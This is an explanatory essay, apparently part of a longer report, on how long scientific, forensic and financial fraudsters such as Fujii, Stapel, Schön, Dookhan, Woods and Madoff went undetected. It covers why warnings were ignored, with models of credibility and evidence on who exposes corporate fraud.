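Papers are usually retracted more slowly for misconduct than for error, but mass retractions can reverse this pattern. Publishers sometimes withdraw hundreds of recent papers at once, for instance after discovering a paper mill, a business that sells invented manuscripts. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, the mean time to retraction was 1.42 years for misconduct and 2.33 years for honest error, because mass retractions in 2023 removed many papers from the year before. *Retractions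 in Rheumatology* reports the more usual pattern, with medians of 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports medians of 849 days for misconduct and 212 days for error, although the error group contained only 15 papers.

It is hard to tell whether journals have become faster at retracting papers. In data from Steen and colleagues, retraction took an average of 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 and 23.8 months for later ones, but right truncation alone would produce a fall of this kind, because recent papers that will be retracted late are not yet in the data. When they grouped the papers by year of retraction instead, the average rose slightly, from 29.6 months before 2003 to 33.8 months afterwards.

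### Why retraction time is not a detection lag

Suppose a scientist publishes one fabricated paper on the first day of each year for ten years. Her university exposes her at the end of the tenth year, and the journals retract all ten papers a year later. The papers are then between two and eleven years old, with a mean age of 6.5 years, but she went undetected for ten. The mean is shorter than that because most of the papers appeared well after she began, even though it includes a year in which the university already knew.

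The German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt has more retractions than anyone else in Oppenlaender's data. Steen and colleagues counted 69 of his papers that journals retracted in 2011 for fraud. The papers had been in print for 80 months on average, and the oldest for 149.

The delay after the first doubts can also be long. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* gives figures from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. Among 20,784 papers that readers had commented on before journals retracted them, the median gap between the first comment and the retraction was 10 months. This is only a rough guide to the warned period, because a first comment may be vague or concern something else, and the figure leaves out papers that drew justified criticism but have not been retracted.

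Most fabricated papers probably never reach these datasets. Steen and colleagues counted 890 retractions for fraud among 21.2 million articles published from 1973 to 2011, or one in about 24,000. They also cite a combined analysis of surveys, which concluded that about 2% of scientists had committed research fraud at least once. If each of those scientists had fabricated only one paper in fifty, at least one paper in 2,500 would be fraudulent, and journals would have retracted no more than about a tenth of the fraudulent papers. The one-in-fifty rate is an assumption, and the survey answers may include lesser offences, so the true share retracted could be quite different.

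Official investigations give a better idea of how long individual fabricators lasted.

| | Start | First warning | Exposure | Trigger | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Early 1990s | April 2000 | June 2012 | Statistical analysis of his trials | About 19 years |
| Diederik Stapel | 2004 or earlier | August 2011 | September 2011 | Report by junior colleagues | At least 7 years |
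| Jan Hendrik Schön | 1998 | May 2002 | September 2002 | Duplicated data | About 4 years |
| Annie Dookhan | 2009 or earlier | 2010 | August 2012 | Colleagues spoke to new managers | At least 3 years |
| Yvonne Woods | 2008 or earlier | July 2018 | November 2023 | An intern's research project | At least 15 years |

### Yoshitaka Fujii and the baseline test

Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published an unusually large number of trials, many of them of drugs against nausea after surgery. In April 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues in Germany wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that, in trial after trial, side effects such as headache were almost equally common in every treatment group. They called the data "incredibly nice". Fujii replied that the results were true and asked how much evidence would count as proof. The journal printed both letters and continued to publish his work.

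Twelve years later Toho University in Tokyo dismissed Fujii because several of his studies lacked ethical approval. A few weeks after that, John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, analysed 168 of his trials. Journal editors then asked the institutions where Fujii had worked to verify his data. In June 2012 a committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists reported on 212 of his papers. It concluded that he had fabricated data in 172, including 126 trials he had invented entirely. It cleared three and could not decide about the other 37.

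Carlisle looked mainly at measurements taken before treatment, such as patients' age, height and weight. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patient goes into which group, so the groups' averages should differ slightly at the start. The size of the differences is predictable. If two groups of 50 patients come from a population whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the difference between their mean ages has a standard deviation of

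10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 years.

About a third of such trials should have a difference of more than 2 years, and only about 8% should have one smaller than 0.2 years. One trial with a difference of 0.1 years is therefore unremarkable. But the probability that ten separate trials would all have differences below 0.2 years is 0.08 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 billion. Someone who invents the averages may well produce this pattern, because similar groups look like good randomisation.

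Carlisle compared the spread of 33 variables in Fujii's trials with the spread expected by chance. The two did not match for 28 of the variables, and some of the mismatches were very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The test used only published figures, so someone could have run a version of it in 2000, when Fujii had already published dozens of trials.

The test can also flag honest trials, for several reasons:

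- Rounding hides small differences. If the trials in the example reported ages only to the nearest year, about one honest trial in five would show identical means. An analyst who treated these as exactly equal would find far too many suspicious trials.
- Some variables move together. Groups with similar weights will usually have similar body mass indexes, so multiplying the two probabilities counts the same coincidence twice.
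- Some trials balance the groups on purpose, for instance by randomising men and women separately. Their groups should be more alike than simple chance would make them.
- Authors sometimes confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is about seven times smaller in a group of 50. An ordinary difference of 2 years then looks enormous.
- Screening many trials produces coincidences. Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials, and a one-in-a-thousand threshold would flag about five of those even if every one were sound.

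A genuine anomaly can also have a cause other than fabrication. Carlisle's larger study flagged PREDIMED, a well-known Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The trial's investigators then found that some participants had not been properly randomised. At one site, a researcher had assigned whole clinics to the same diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version. The test had detected a real problem but could not identify what kind. It also misses baseline figures that a careful fabricator produces with a random-number generator or copies from real patients.

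### Diederik Stapel

Stapel was a prominent social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He often designed an experiment with a student or colleague, said he would have it run at a school where he had contacts, and came back with a finished dataset. This saved his co-authors a lot of work, but it also meant that many of them had never seen a participant or a completed questionnaire from their own studies.

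In August 2011 three junior researchers, who had spent months gathering evidence that Stapel's data were fake, took it to the head of his department. Stapel soon admitted fabricating data, and the university suspended him in September. Committees at the three Dutch universities where he had worked established fraud in 55 publications. The proven cases went back to 2004, but the committees also found signs of fraud in papers from as early as 1996, so his fraud may have gone undetected for 15 years.

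Stapel was exposed within a few weeks of the documented warning. Others had doubted his results before, and the committees criticised senior colleagues for not pursuing such doubts. The unwarned period includes years when people had doubts but left no documented, specific warning, which is one reason to be cautious about long unwarned periods in other cases.

### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey who claimed a series of breakthroughs, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. In 2001 he averaged a new paper every eight days. In the spring of 2002 physicists at other institutions noticed that his papers about different experiments contained the same curves, including the same noise, the small random fluctuations in any measurement. Noise differs between experiments even when the curves have the same shape.

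They alerted Bell Labs in May. A committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University considered 24 allegations and in September found misconduct in 16 of them, in work done between 1998 and 2001. The committee had little evidence besides the published papers and the files Schön supplied. He had deleted most of his original data files, he said because his computer had run out of space. He had also not kept proper laboratory notebooks and could produce no working devices.

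Fujii and Schön both fabricated data without realistic random variation. Fujii's groups varied too little, and Schön reused fluctuations that should have been different each time. Outsiders could detect both problems from the published papers alone. The evidence against Stapel came from people who worked near him, although his publications were just as open to inspection.

### When a failed replication exposes fabrication

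Several laboratories tried and failed to reproduce Schön's results, which scientists often say is how fabrication gets exposed, but many of the people involved blamed themselves. Some of his devices needed a very thin insulating layer that he said he had made with a machine at his old university in Germany, and it was easy to believe that the machine was unusually good or that Schön was unusually skilled.

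In fields where honest experiments often fail on repetition, it is reasonable to assume that a failed replication has an innocent explanation. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and obtained a statistically significant result in only about 36%. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 published findings are fabricated, and that 95% of the fabricated findings and 60% of the honest ones fail to replicate. Fabrication then accounts for 19 failures and honest work for 588, so a failed replication raises the probability of fabrication from 2% to only about 3%. If just 5% of honest findings failed, a failed replication would raise that probability to 28%, enough to justify asking for the original data.

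Replication also tests whether a claim is true, not whether the researcher fabricated the data. Michael LaCour, a graduate student in California, reported in 2014 that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could lastingly change a voter's mind about same-sex marriage. Two researchers planning similar work tried to reconstruct his method. According to Retraction Watch, once they obtained his dataset they quickly realised that the results did not make sense. They published their evidence about five months after his paper appeared, without waiting for a replication to fail. When they later ran their own study, on attitudes to transgender people, they found that a single conversation could have a lasting effect. A replication that tested only this general claim might have supported LaCour's finding.

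Preparing to replicate a study can expose fabrication better than the replication itself, because it gives outsiders a reason to ask for materials, contacts and raw data. A fabricator can blame a failed replication on the other laboratory, but will find it harder to explain why the survey company has never heard of the project.

### Annie Dookhan

Unlike most scientists, a forensic laboratory can test the same sample again. If a second chemist finds no cocaine in a bag that the first chemist reported as cocaine, differences in skill or experimental conditions are unlikely to explain it. But retesting exposes an invented result only when the result is wrong. If the police are right about 95% of the bags they submit as cocaine, a chemist who writes "cocaine" every time without testing will be right 95% of the time. Someone who retested 20 of her bags would have a 36% chance of finding no mistakes.

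Dookhan worked at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003. In August 2012 she confessed to reporting results for samples she had not fully tested, and to tampering with some samples to turn negative results positive. She told the police she had skipped tests for two or three years. She could have been doing it for longer, because she was already handling an unusually high number of samples in March 2004 (902 that month).

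The most detailed account is the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014). In June 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that defendants could require forensic analysts to testify, and Dookhan spent about 92 hours in court over the next six months. Yet she processed 617 samples in December, though she marked 87 of them "not tested". Her supervisor was concerned but thought she was rushing in order to please people.

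In January 2010, managers had him and a colleague audit a month of Dookhan's paperwork. They found some missing entries, which they considered minor, but did not look at the underlying test data. For one sample that she had reported as cocaine, the confirming instrument had detected no cocaine on the first two runs and a strong signal on the third.

In the following months a senior chemist, Michael Lawler, told two supervisors that she could not have done all the tests she claimed. This was the first specific and correct warning. In the spring of 2011 he began secretly checking how much of a testing chemical she used and how many used microscope slides she threw away. This gave him an independent check, because a chemist who skips tests discards too few slides. He also went to his union, but an official warned him against defaming a colleague, and he stopped raising the matter.

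The laboratory required a second chemist to confirm results on an instrument. One of these chemists also noticed that Dookhan's samples were sent back unusually often because the two sets of results disagreed. Two colleagues found that she had forged their initials. The laboratory reviewed five to ten randomly chosen samples a month and retested some of them, but Dookhan was among those who signed off on the reviews.

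In June 2011 an evidence officer found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without signing them out. The logbook lines for those samples were still blank when managers met four days later, but by the next day somebody had filled them in and forged a colleague's initials. Managers moved her to a desk job but let her finish the samples she had, and told nobody outside the building for more than five months. She resigned in March 2012. The state police took over the laboratory on 1 July, and two days later two employees asked to speak to the new director in private. This led to a criminal investigation, and she confessed eight weeks later.

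### Yvonne Woods

Missy Woods was a DNA analyst at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation from 1994 to 2023. *Inside the investigation of a Colorado Bureau of Investigation scientist's years of misconduct* (Bradbury, 2024) reports that she handled two to three times as many cases as other analysts and worked the maximum overtime. Managers gave her awards and the most prominent cases.

The internal investigation found that she had altered or deleted data from the step that measures how much DNA a sample contains (Hassenstab, 2024, *Report of Investigation*). The instrument counts the copying cycles needed before the DNA becomes detectable and calculates the quantity from that count. A spreadsheet with a cycle count but no quantity therefore means that someone deleted the quantity. Many of the deletions concerned reagent blanks, control tubes that should contain chemicals but no DNA. DNA in a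 blank suggests contamination, and deleting the figure avoided the extra work of investigating it. In some cases she also reported that there was no male DNA when the instrument had found a small amount.

In March 2014 a colleague reviewing Woods's work found a missing quantity and told the technical manager, who had Woods correct it. Nobody opened a formal incident record. In July 2018 another reviewer noticed a deletion in a triple-murder case, retrieved the original data from the instrument and confirmed that Woods had removed the figure. That discovery is the first documented warning, and exposure came 64 months later. If the 2014 conversation counts as a warning, exposure took more than nine and a half years.

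In 2018 the laboratory took Woods off casework for about three months and asked the technical manager to review about six months of her work. According to Bradbury, the manager spent a few days on this and found nothing else. The manager had long known Woods and believed the deletion was a mistake. The reviewer who had caught it suggested exporting results from the instrument in a form that analysts could not edit, but the manager thought this an overreaction. Analysts also steered their work towards friendly reviewers, and two who distrusted Woods avoided reviewing hers. As a result, the people most likely to spot another deletion saw less of her work.

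Woods's deception ended by accident in September 2023, when an intern copying old data for a research project on sexual assault swabs noticed a missing quantity in one of Woods's cases. Within two weeks the laboratory had found more than 30 affected cases. An outside body had renewed the laboratory's accreditation that April. Unlike a reviewer, the intern had no reason to defer to Woods or to stop after one case. Woods pleaded guilty to four felonies in June 2026. The First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Former CBI Lab Analyst Missy Woods Pleads Guilty* (2026) dates the crimes from 2008 to 2023, though by 2024 the laboratory had identified problems in cases from as early as 1994.

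High output was a useful warning sign for both analysts, but weak evidence on its own. Every laboratory has a fastest worker, and some samples, such as marijuana, are quick to test. Marijuana made up 384 of Dookhan's 902 samples in March 2004. Her output was more suspicious when it stayed high while she was spending days in court, and more suspicious still when she used too few supplies. Both laboratories had this kind of evidence or could easily have collected it, but their managers valued the speed.

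### The cost of reopening past results

Exposing a fabricator does not show which of her results are false, so someone has to review all of them. The amount of work depends on her total output as well as on how many results she invented. An analyst who processes 500 samples a month adds 6,000 results a year to the eventual review.

The Massachusetts legislature set aside $30 million for the courts within six months of Dookhan's confession. By March 2014 defendants had filed well over 1,000 motions for new trials, and courts had released about 500 people, some of whom had reoffended. The state's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the laboratory for 39 months and found no evidence that any other chemist there had deliberately falsified results, but it advised treating as suspect every sample for which Dookhan had been the main chemist. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more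 than 21,000 drug cases. Many of those defendants had probably possessed drugs, but the courts could no longer reliably tell which ones.

In Colorado, reviewers had identified 652 affected cases by January 2024 and 809 by September. Colorado Politics' *Disgraced ex CBI analyst Missy Woods sentenced to prison in DNA scandal* (2026) reports that Woods was sentenced to ten years and gives the latest total as 1,045 cases, about a tenth of those she had worked on. The state set aside about $7.5 million, mostly for retesting and for prosecutors' work on wrongful-conviction claims. The review also took staff away from new cases, and the time to process a rape kit rose to more than 500 days.

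The laboratory had routinely deleted old files from its DNA instruments, so for work after August 2019 reviewers often could not compare Woods's spreadsheets with the original measurements. The bureau's list of 1,045 tainted cases may also be incomplete. It did not include the case of Michael Clark, who had spent more than 12 years in prison. A court vacated his murder conviction in 2025 after an independent laboratory's results disagreed with some of Woods's conclusions.

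## Why warnings went unheeded and what finally brought exposure

A colleague caught Missy Woods deleting data in 2018, German doctors questioned Fujii's results in 2000, and Hanssen's brother-in-law reported him in 1990. All of them were right, but years passed before anyone exposed the deceptions. The best-documented example of how an organisation can mishandle such warnings is the Bernard Madoff case, because the inspector general of the SEC, the US securities regulator, traced what the agency did with every complaint it received about him.

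### Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a large, genuine share-dealing firm in New York. He also managed money for charities, pension funds, wealthy families and feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. This second business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he used some clients' deposits to pay other clients' withdrawals. Clients' statements listed trades he had never made.

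#### The disputed start

Madoff said in his guilty plea that, to the best of his recollection, the fraud began in the early 1990s (CNNMoney, *Read what Madoff told the judge*, 2009). He later told a journalist that he had entered a legal "gray area" some time after the 1987 crash (Financial Advisor, *Bernard Madoff, Mastermind of Giant Ponzi Scheme, Dies at 82*). His employees' pleas point to earlier dates. ABA Journal's *$65B Madoff Ponzi Scheme May Have Begun As Early as 1984* covers the evidence for the 1980s, and The Forward's *Bernie Madoff Scam Started Earlier* reported that David Kugel, a trader at the firm since 1970, would admit to taking part from the early 1970s.

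*Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (2024) found no evidence that the trades on clients' statements took place, even in the 1970s. On some days, the supposed trades in a security exceeded the whole market's reported volume. Dubinsky was working for the trustee who is recovering money for the victims. The trustee has an interest in showing that the fraud began early, while some early investors want a later date because it would make their first profits genuine. But a former prosecutor on the case told Financial Advisor (*Madoff Clients Fighting for Fortunes Get Help From the Con Man*) that all the evidence pointed to fraud since at least the mid-1970s. The fraud went undetected for about 17 years by Madoff's account and more than 35 by Kugel's.

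#### The warnings

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) states that between June 1992 and December 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints that should have made it ask whether Madoff was trading at all. The SEC also knew of two magazine articles from 2001 that questioned his unusually steady returns.

The 1992 complaint was about Avellino & Bienes, an unregistered firm that offered "100%" safe investments and placed all its clients' money with Madoff. The SEC correctly suspected a Ponzi scheme but thought Avellino & Bienes, not Madoff, was running it. In May 2000, Harry Markopolos gave the first warning about Madoff that was both specific and correct.

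Markopolos's employer, a Boston investment company, had asked him to work out how Madoff earned his returns. He wrote in his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research had convinced him mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. He sent the SEC's Boston office eight pages. He submitted expanded versions in 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

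One of his arguments was that the returns Madoff reported did not fit the strategy he described. Madoff said he bought shares in S&P 100 companies, bought options that limited the loss if the market fell, and sold options that gave away gains above a certain level. Such a fund should still rise and fall with the market, though by less, but Madoff reported steady gains whatever the market did.

The other argument was that Madoff's strategy required more options than the exchange reported. One S&P 100 option covers 100 times the value of the index. If the index stands at 600, an option covers $60,000 of shares, and protecting $9 billion of shares takes 150,000 options. Anyone could compare that number with the exchange's figure. A hedge fund manager who complained to the SEC in 2003 had noticed the problem, as had employees of another investment firm, whose internal emails SEC examiners found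 in 2004. In the emails, the employees also explained that Madoff could not be trading the options privately, because nobody could plausibly be taking the other side of such large trades.

In testimony to Congress, Markopolos estimated what the delay cost. He put the fraud at $3–7 billion when he first wrote to the SEC, $12–20 billion at his second submission, $30 billion at his third and $50 billion at the end (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009).

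#### What the SEC checked

The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business. The table combines the examination and investigation of 1992.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | The independent check that failed to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Complaints about Avellino & Bienes | Staff got the share depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository |
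| 2004, Washington | The hedge fund manager's complaint | Staff drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' regulator, NASD, but never sent it |
| 2005, New York | The investment firm's emails | Barclays reported no recent trades in Madoff's account, and nobody followed this up |
| 2006, New York | Markopolos's third submission | Staff had Madoff's account number at the depository but did not ask what the account held |

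The SEC's own record shows that its examiners in 1992 wanted to verify that Madoff was holding Avellino & Bienes's securities in separate accounts at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which records how many shares each broker holds. This was the right thing to check, but Madoff supplied the records. According to Carrier Management (2013), a witness at the later trial of Madoff's employees described how they had doctored old statements around that time, turning one suspicious transfer into a dividend from General Motors. Avellino & Bienes's clients got all their money back. This must have reassured the SEC, which seems not to have considered that Madoff could have taken the money from other clients.

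The 2004 examination began more than six months after the complaint. It focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, because that was the team's area of expertise. The staff decided that the NASD data would take too long to review. Their managers then moved them to another project, and they never returned to Madoff.

The New York office began a nearly identical examination without knowing about the first one, and learned of the first from Madoff. He told the examiners that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options, although his trade confirmations to one feeder fund showed options trades in 2005. The examiners could have discovered this by asking the fund. They wanted to visit the funds, but their supervisor told them not to, apparently because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from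 Madoff. One examiner guessed that Madoff's excellent timing came from good connections in Europe. These details come from the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009).

A lawyer who had recently graduated and had never led an investigation did much of the work on the SEC's 2006 investigation of Madoff, Benefits Canada reported. NASD told SEC staff that Madoff had held no options on a date they asked about, but they did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly trading with him but decided not to send it. Madoff gave them his DTC account number on a Friday and expected them to call DTC on the Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

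#### What a call to the depository would have shown

Consultants working for the inspector general carried out the missing checks in 2009. For 26 January 2005, Madoff's paperwork for one feeder fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC's records showed that his whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, about one for every 400 he claimed.

The discrepancy in trading was smaller than the discrepancy in holdings. Another feeder fund's statements showed between two and twelve times as much trading in each stock as Madoff's firm had reported to NASD. His genuine business traded the same stocks in large volumes, which partly hid the missing trades, but it held few shares overnight. An examiner who compared trading volumes might have accepted an excuse about European markets, but a 400-fold shortage of shares would have been much harder to explain.

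Even the DTC check might have revealed little if an examiner picked the wrong day, because Madoff often claimed to have moved all his clients' money into US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold. The feeder funds and their auditors had no right to DTC's records, so only the regulators and a few market bodies could make the decisive comparison.

Clients could have made a simpler check by comparing their statements with a calendar and the prices in old newspapers. Dubinsky found hundreds of thousands of trades recorded at prices outside the day's range, and thousands that had supposedly settled on weekends or holidays.

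The failed inquiries made matters worse because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured many of them. Kotz found no evidence that a financial or personal connection with Madoff's family had influenced the examiners.

#### The auditor and the collapse

Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, was a three-person firm in a suburban strip mall, according to *The Madoff Case*, an unsigned online history. Two of the complaints questioned the auditor's independence, but neither team of examiners looked into it. Dubinsky reports that templates for the firm's audit opinions turned up in Madoff's own offices. David Friehling pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted he had not carried out proper audits, but denied knowing about the Ponzi scheme. Like BF Borgers, he had vouched for work he had not done. The firm's size alone gave examiners reason to be suspicious, because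 three people could not have audited a business as large as Madoff's.

In the autumn of 2008 share prices crashed, and clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion that Madoff did not have. On 10 December he told senior employees that the business was "all one big lie", as ABC News' *Mets Owner Among Hedge Fund Fraud Victims* reported. His sons turned him in eight years and seven months after Markopolos's first submission, and the SEC's checks played no part in exposing the fraud.

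### The presumption of honesty

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, may explain why the examiners were so patient with Madoff. Levine argues that people do not normally consider whether they are hearing a lie until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. If the suspicion does not grow strong enough, they go back to believing. Levine considers this sensible on the whole, because most of what people hear is honest and constant suspicion would make it hard to learn or cooperate.

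Once people are suspicious, questioning the suspect helps little. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments from 206 documents, with 24,483 participants. In a typical experiment, people watched or listened to short statements, about half of them lies, and judged which were true without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. Police officers and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else.

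Suppose one in ten of the people an examiner interviews is lying, and the examiner is as accurate as these participants. Then 9% of the people who seem honest are lying, compared with 12% of those who seem dishonest, so the interview hardly changes the odds that someone is lying.

When people catch lies in daily life, they seldom do so just by watching the liar. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues, 202 students described a lie they had discovered. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. About 2% had relied only on the liar's behaviour at the time.

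One of critics' two main objections is that students telling trivial lies in a laboratory have little to fear, so they may give little away. In 2009, Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed studies of police officers and found that their average accuracy was about 67% when the lies had serious consequences and 55% when they did not. Bond and DePaulo, who analyzed a larger collection of studies, found that high-stakes lies were no easier to detect. Even 67% accuracy would be a poor basis for clearing someone who might be running a fraud worth billions.

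Chris Street raises a different objection, that belief may not be an automatic starting point. Street argues that people who lack good clues make a reasonable guess from the context, and they guess "honest" because honesty is common. In a setting where lying is common, they would guess "lying". If Street is right, telling examiners how often earlier suspects turned out to be lying should change their judgement, whereas an automatic habit would be harder to change.

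Neither version fully explains the Madoff case. SEC staff caught him in contradictions almost at once, but they suspected him of trading ahead of customers or of failing to register as an adviser. When they found no proof of the first, they took his other answers at face value. Many private firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. They had their own money at stake, and they could decline without the proof an SEC examiner needed.

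Personal dislike mattered too. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that an SEC branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined the thick file he offered. Markopolos's evidence was arithmetic, which someone could have checked without liking or trusting him.

### When honesty is an investment

A good record makes people less inclined to check, so a deceiver has a reason to build one. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this with a decision-maker who repeatedly acts on an adviser's reports. The adviser may be a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. The truth comes out after each decision, so a single lie exposes an enemy for good.

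In a simple two-round example, the correct answer in each round is either 0 or 1, with equal chances. The adviser knows the answer and reports it, and an official then picks a number between 0 and 1. The official's loss is the squared error multiplied by the importance of the decision, which is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. The official thinks there is an 80% chance the adviser is a friend.

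In the second round an enemy has no reputation left to protect and will lie. The official allows for this by choosing 0.8 when the report is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. An enemy's lie therefore causes a loss of 10 × 0.8² = 6.4.

The enemy could also lie in the first round. If the official fully believes that report, the lie causes a loss of 1 × 1² = 1. But the official then ignores the second report and chooses 0.5, which causes a loss of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The total is 3.5, well below 6.4, so the enemy does better by telling the truth first.

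The official learns nothing from the accurate first report, because a friend and an enemy would both have made it, so the chance that the adviser is a friend is still 80%. If the two decisions were equally important, an enemy would lie in the first round about 83% of the time, and an accurate report would raise the official's confidence from 80% to 96%. A good record is therefore strong evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would have had reason to lie by now, and years of accurate reports on minor matters are weak evidence that the next report on a major one will be accurate.

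The British followed this logic when they let Garbo send the Germans accurate information before the Normandy landings. Madoff followed it by paying withdrawals on time. These genuine payments encouraged clients to leave much larger sums with him.

#### Hiding lies among mistakes

In Sobel's model, a deceiver can lie only once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, considers company insiders, journalists and financial "gurus" whose announcements move share prices. It changes one of Sobel's assumptions by making these advisers' information imperfect, so even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong. The public cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so a deceiver can manipulate prices repeatedly.

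Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses a third of the reports, so is right 60% of the time. A client starts 80% confident that the adviser is honest. One wrong report is twice as likely from the dishonest adviser (40% against 20%), so the client's confidence falls to 67%. In Sobel's model it would have fallen to zero. If the dishonest adviser makes the expected four mistakes in the first ten reports, the client is still 58% confident. After 20 reports with eight mistakes, confidence is down to 33%, which may be low enough for the client to leave but is far from proof of dishonesty.

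A deceiver who lies less often takes much longer to detect. One who reverses only a tenth of the reports is right 74% of the time, and about 100 reports then provide as much evidence as ten did before. If those few lies concern the most important decisions, they may do most of the damage.

Both models assume that the truth comes out after every report. Madoff's clients received statements for years without anyone comparing them with the depository's records, so their confidence could grow without evidence. Comparing more reports with the facts would speed up learning. So would asking for the evidence behind a wrong report, because an honest adviser can usually show how the mistake happened.

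### Checks that the suspect controls or the checker pays for

Even a document from a trustworthy source offers no protection if it passes through the suspect's hands. In 1992, the SEC requested DTC's records from Madoff rather than from DTC. According to Dubinsky, Madoff's staff produced imitations of DTC's computer screens, so anyone who asked them for proof could receive a convincing forgery. Satyam's auditors made a similar mistake when they let the company handle its own bank confirmations, as did the Massachusetts laboratory that let Dookhan sign off on reviews.

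A check can also fail because the person responsible for it has more to lose than to gain by making it. If the New York supervisor had let his examiners contact the feeder funds and Madoff had been honest, the supervisor might have faced an angry firm and, he feared, a lawsuit. If he did nothing and Madoff was a fraud, investors would bear the losses. Everyone in an oversight office can be safest making only inquiries that cause no trouble, even when their job requires more.

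Auditors have a similar problem because their clients pay them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that large companies normally changed auditor in about 5% of cases, compared with about 15% when someone outside the company had revealed a fraud and 50% when the auditor had. Only 16 auditors in the sample revealed a fraud, so the 50% represents eight lost clients, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. There was also no good evidence that auditors who revealed a fraud attracted new clients.

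### Who reveals corporate fraud

The same study, by Dyck and colleagues, who also carried out the Arthur Andersen research, is the best evidence on who exposes large corporate frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed it. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with discovering Enron's fraud, instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for exposing it.

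In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. Outsiders and individual employees revealed the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
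| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

The SEC and auditors, whose job is to protect investors, together account for only 17%. The figure for short sellers is partly a guess, because they appeared openly in five cases and the researchers added 17 in which bets against the company had risen sharply just before the news. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 23%, probably because reporters gain most from exposing a famous company.

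The frauds that analysts revealed had lasted a median of nine months, compared with 17 months for employees and 23 for the SEC. These are the periods named in the lawsuits, capped at three years, so they allow only a rough comparison. Analysts may detect fraud faster, or they may notice frauds that are easier to see.

#### Access and rewards

Dyck and colleagues then tested what the successful groups had in common. Good access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to be the one that revealed a given fraud. A financial reward added 23 points, and a possible career benefit added 11.5. Access made no clear difference when larger frauds were given more weight, perhaps because a large enough reward makes it worthwhile to search for information.

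Employees have the best access to information about a fraud, since many learn of it just by doing their jobs, but they usually suffer for speaking up. Among those who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, left under pressure or lost important responsibilities. Well over a third of the employees who spoke up stayed anonymous.

The False Claims Act, an American law, changes that calculation for frauds against the government. It entitles a person who reports one to between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others.

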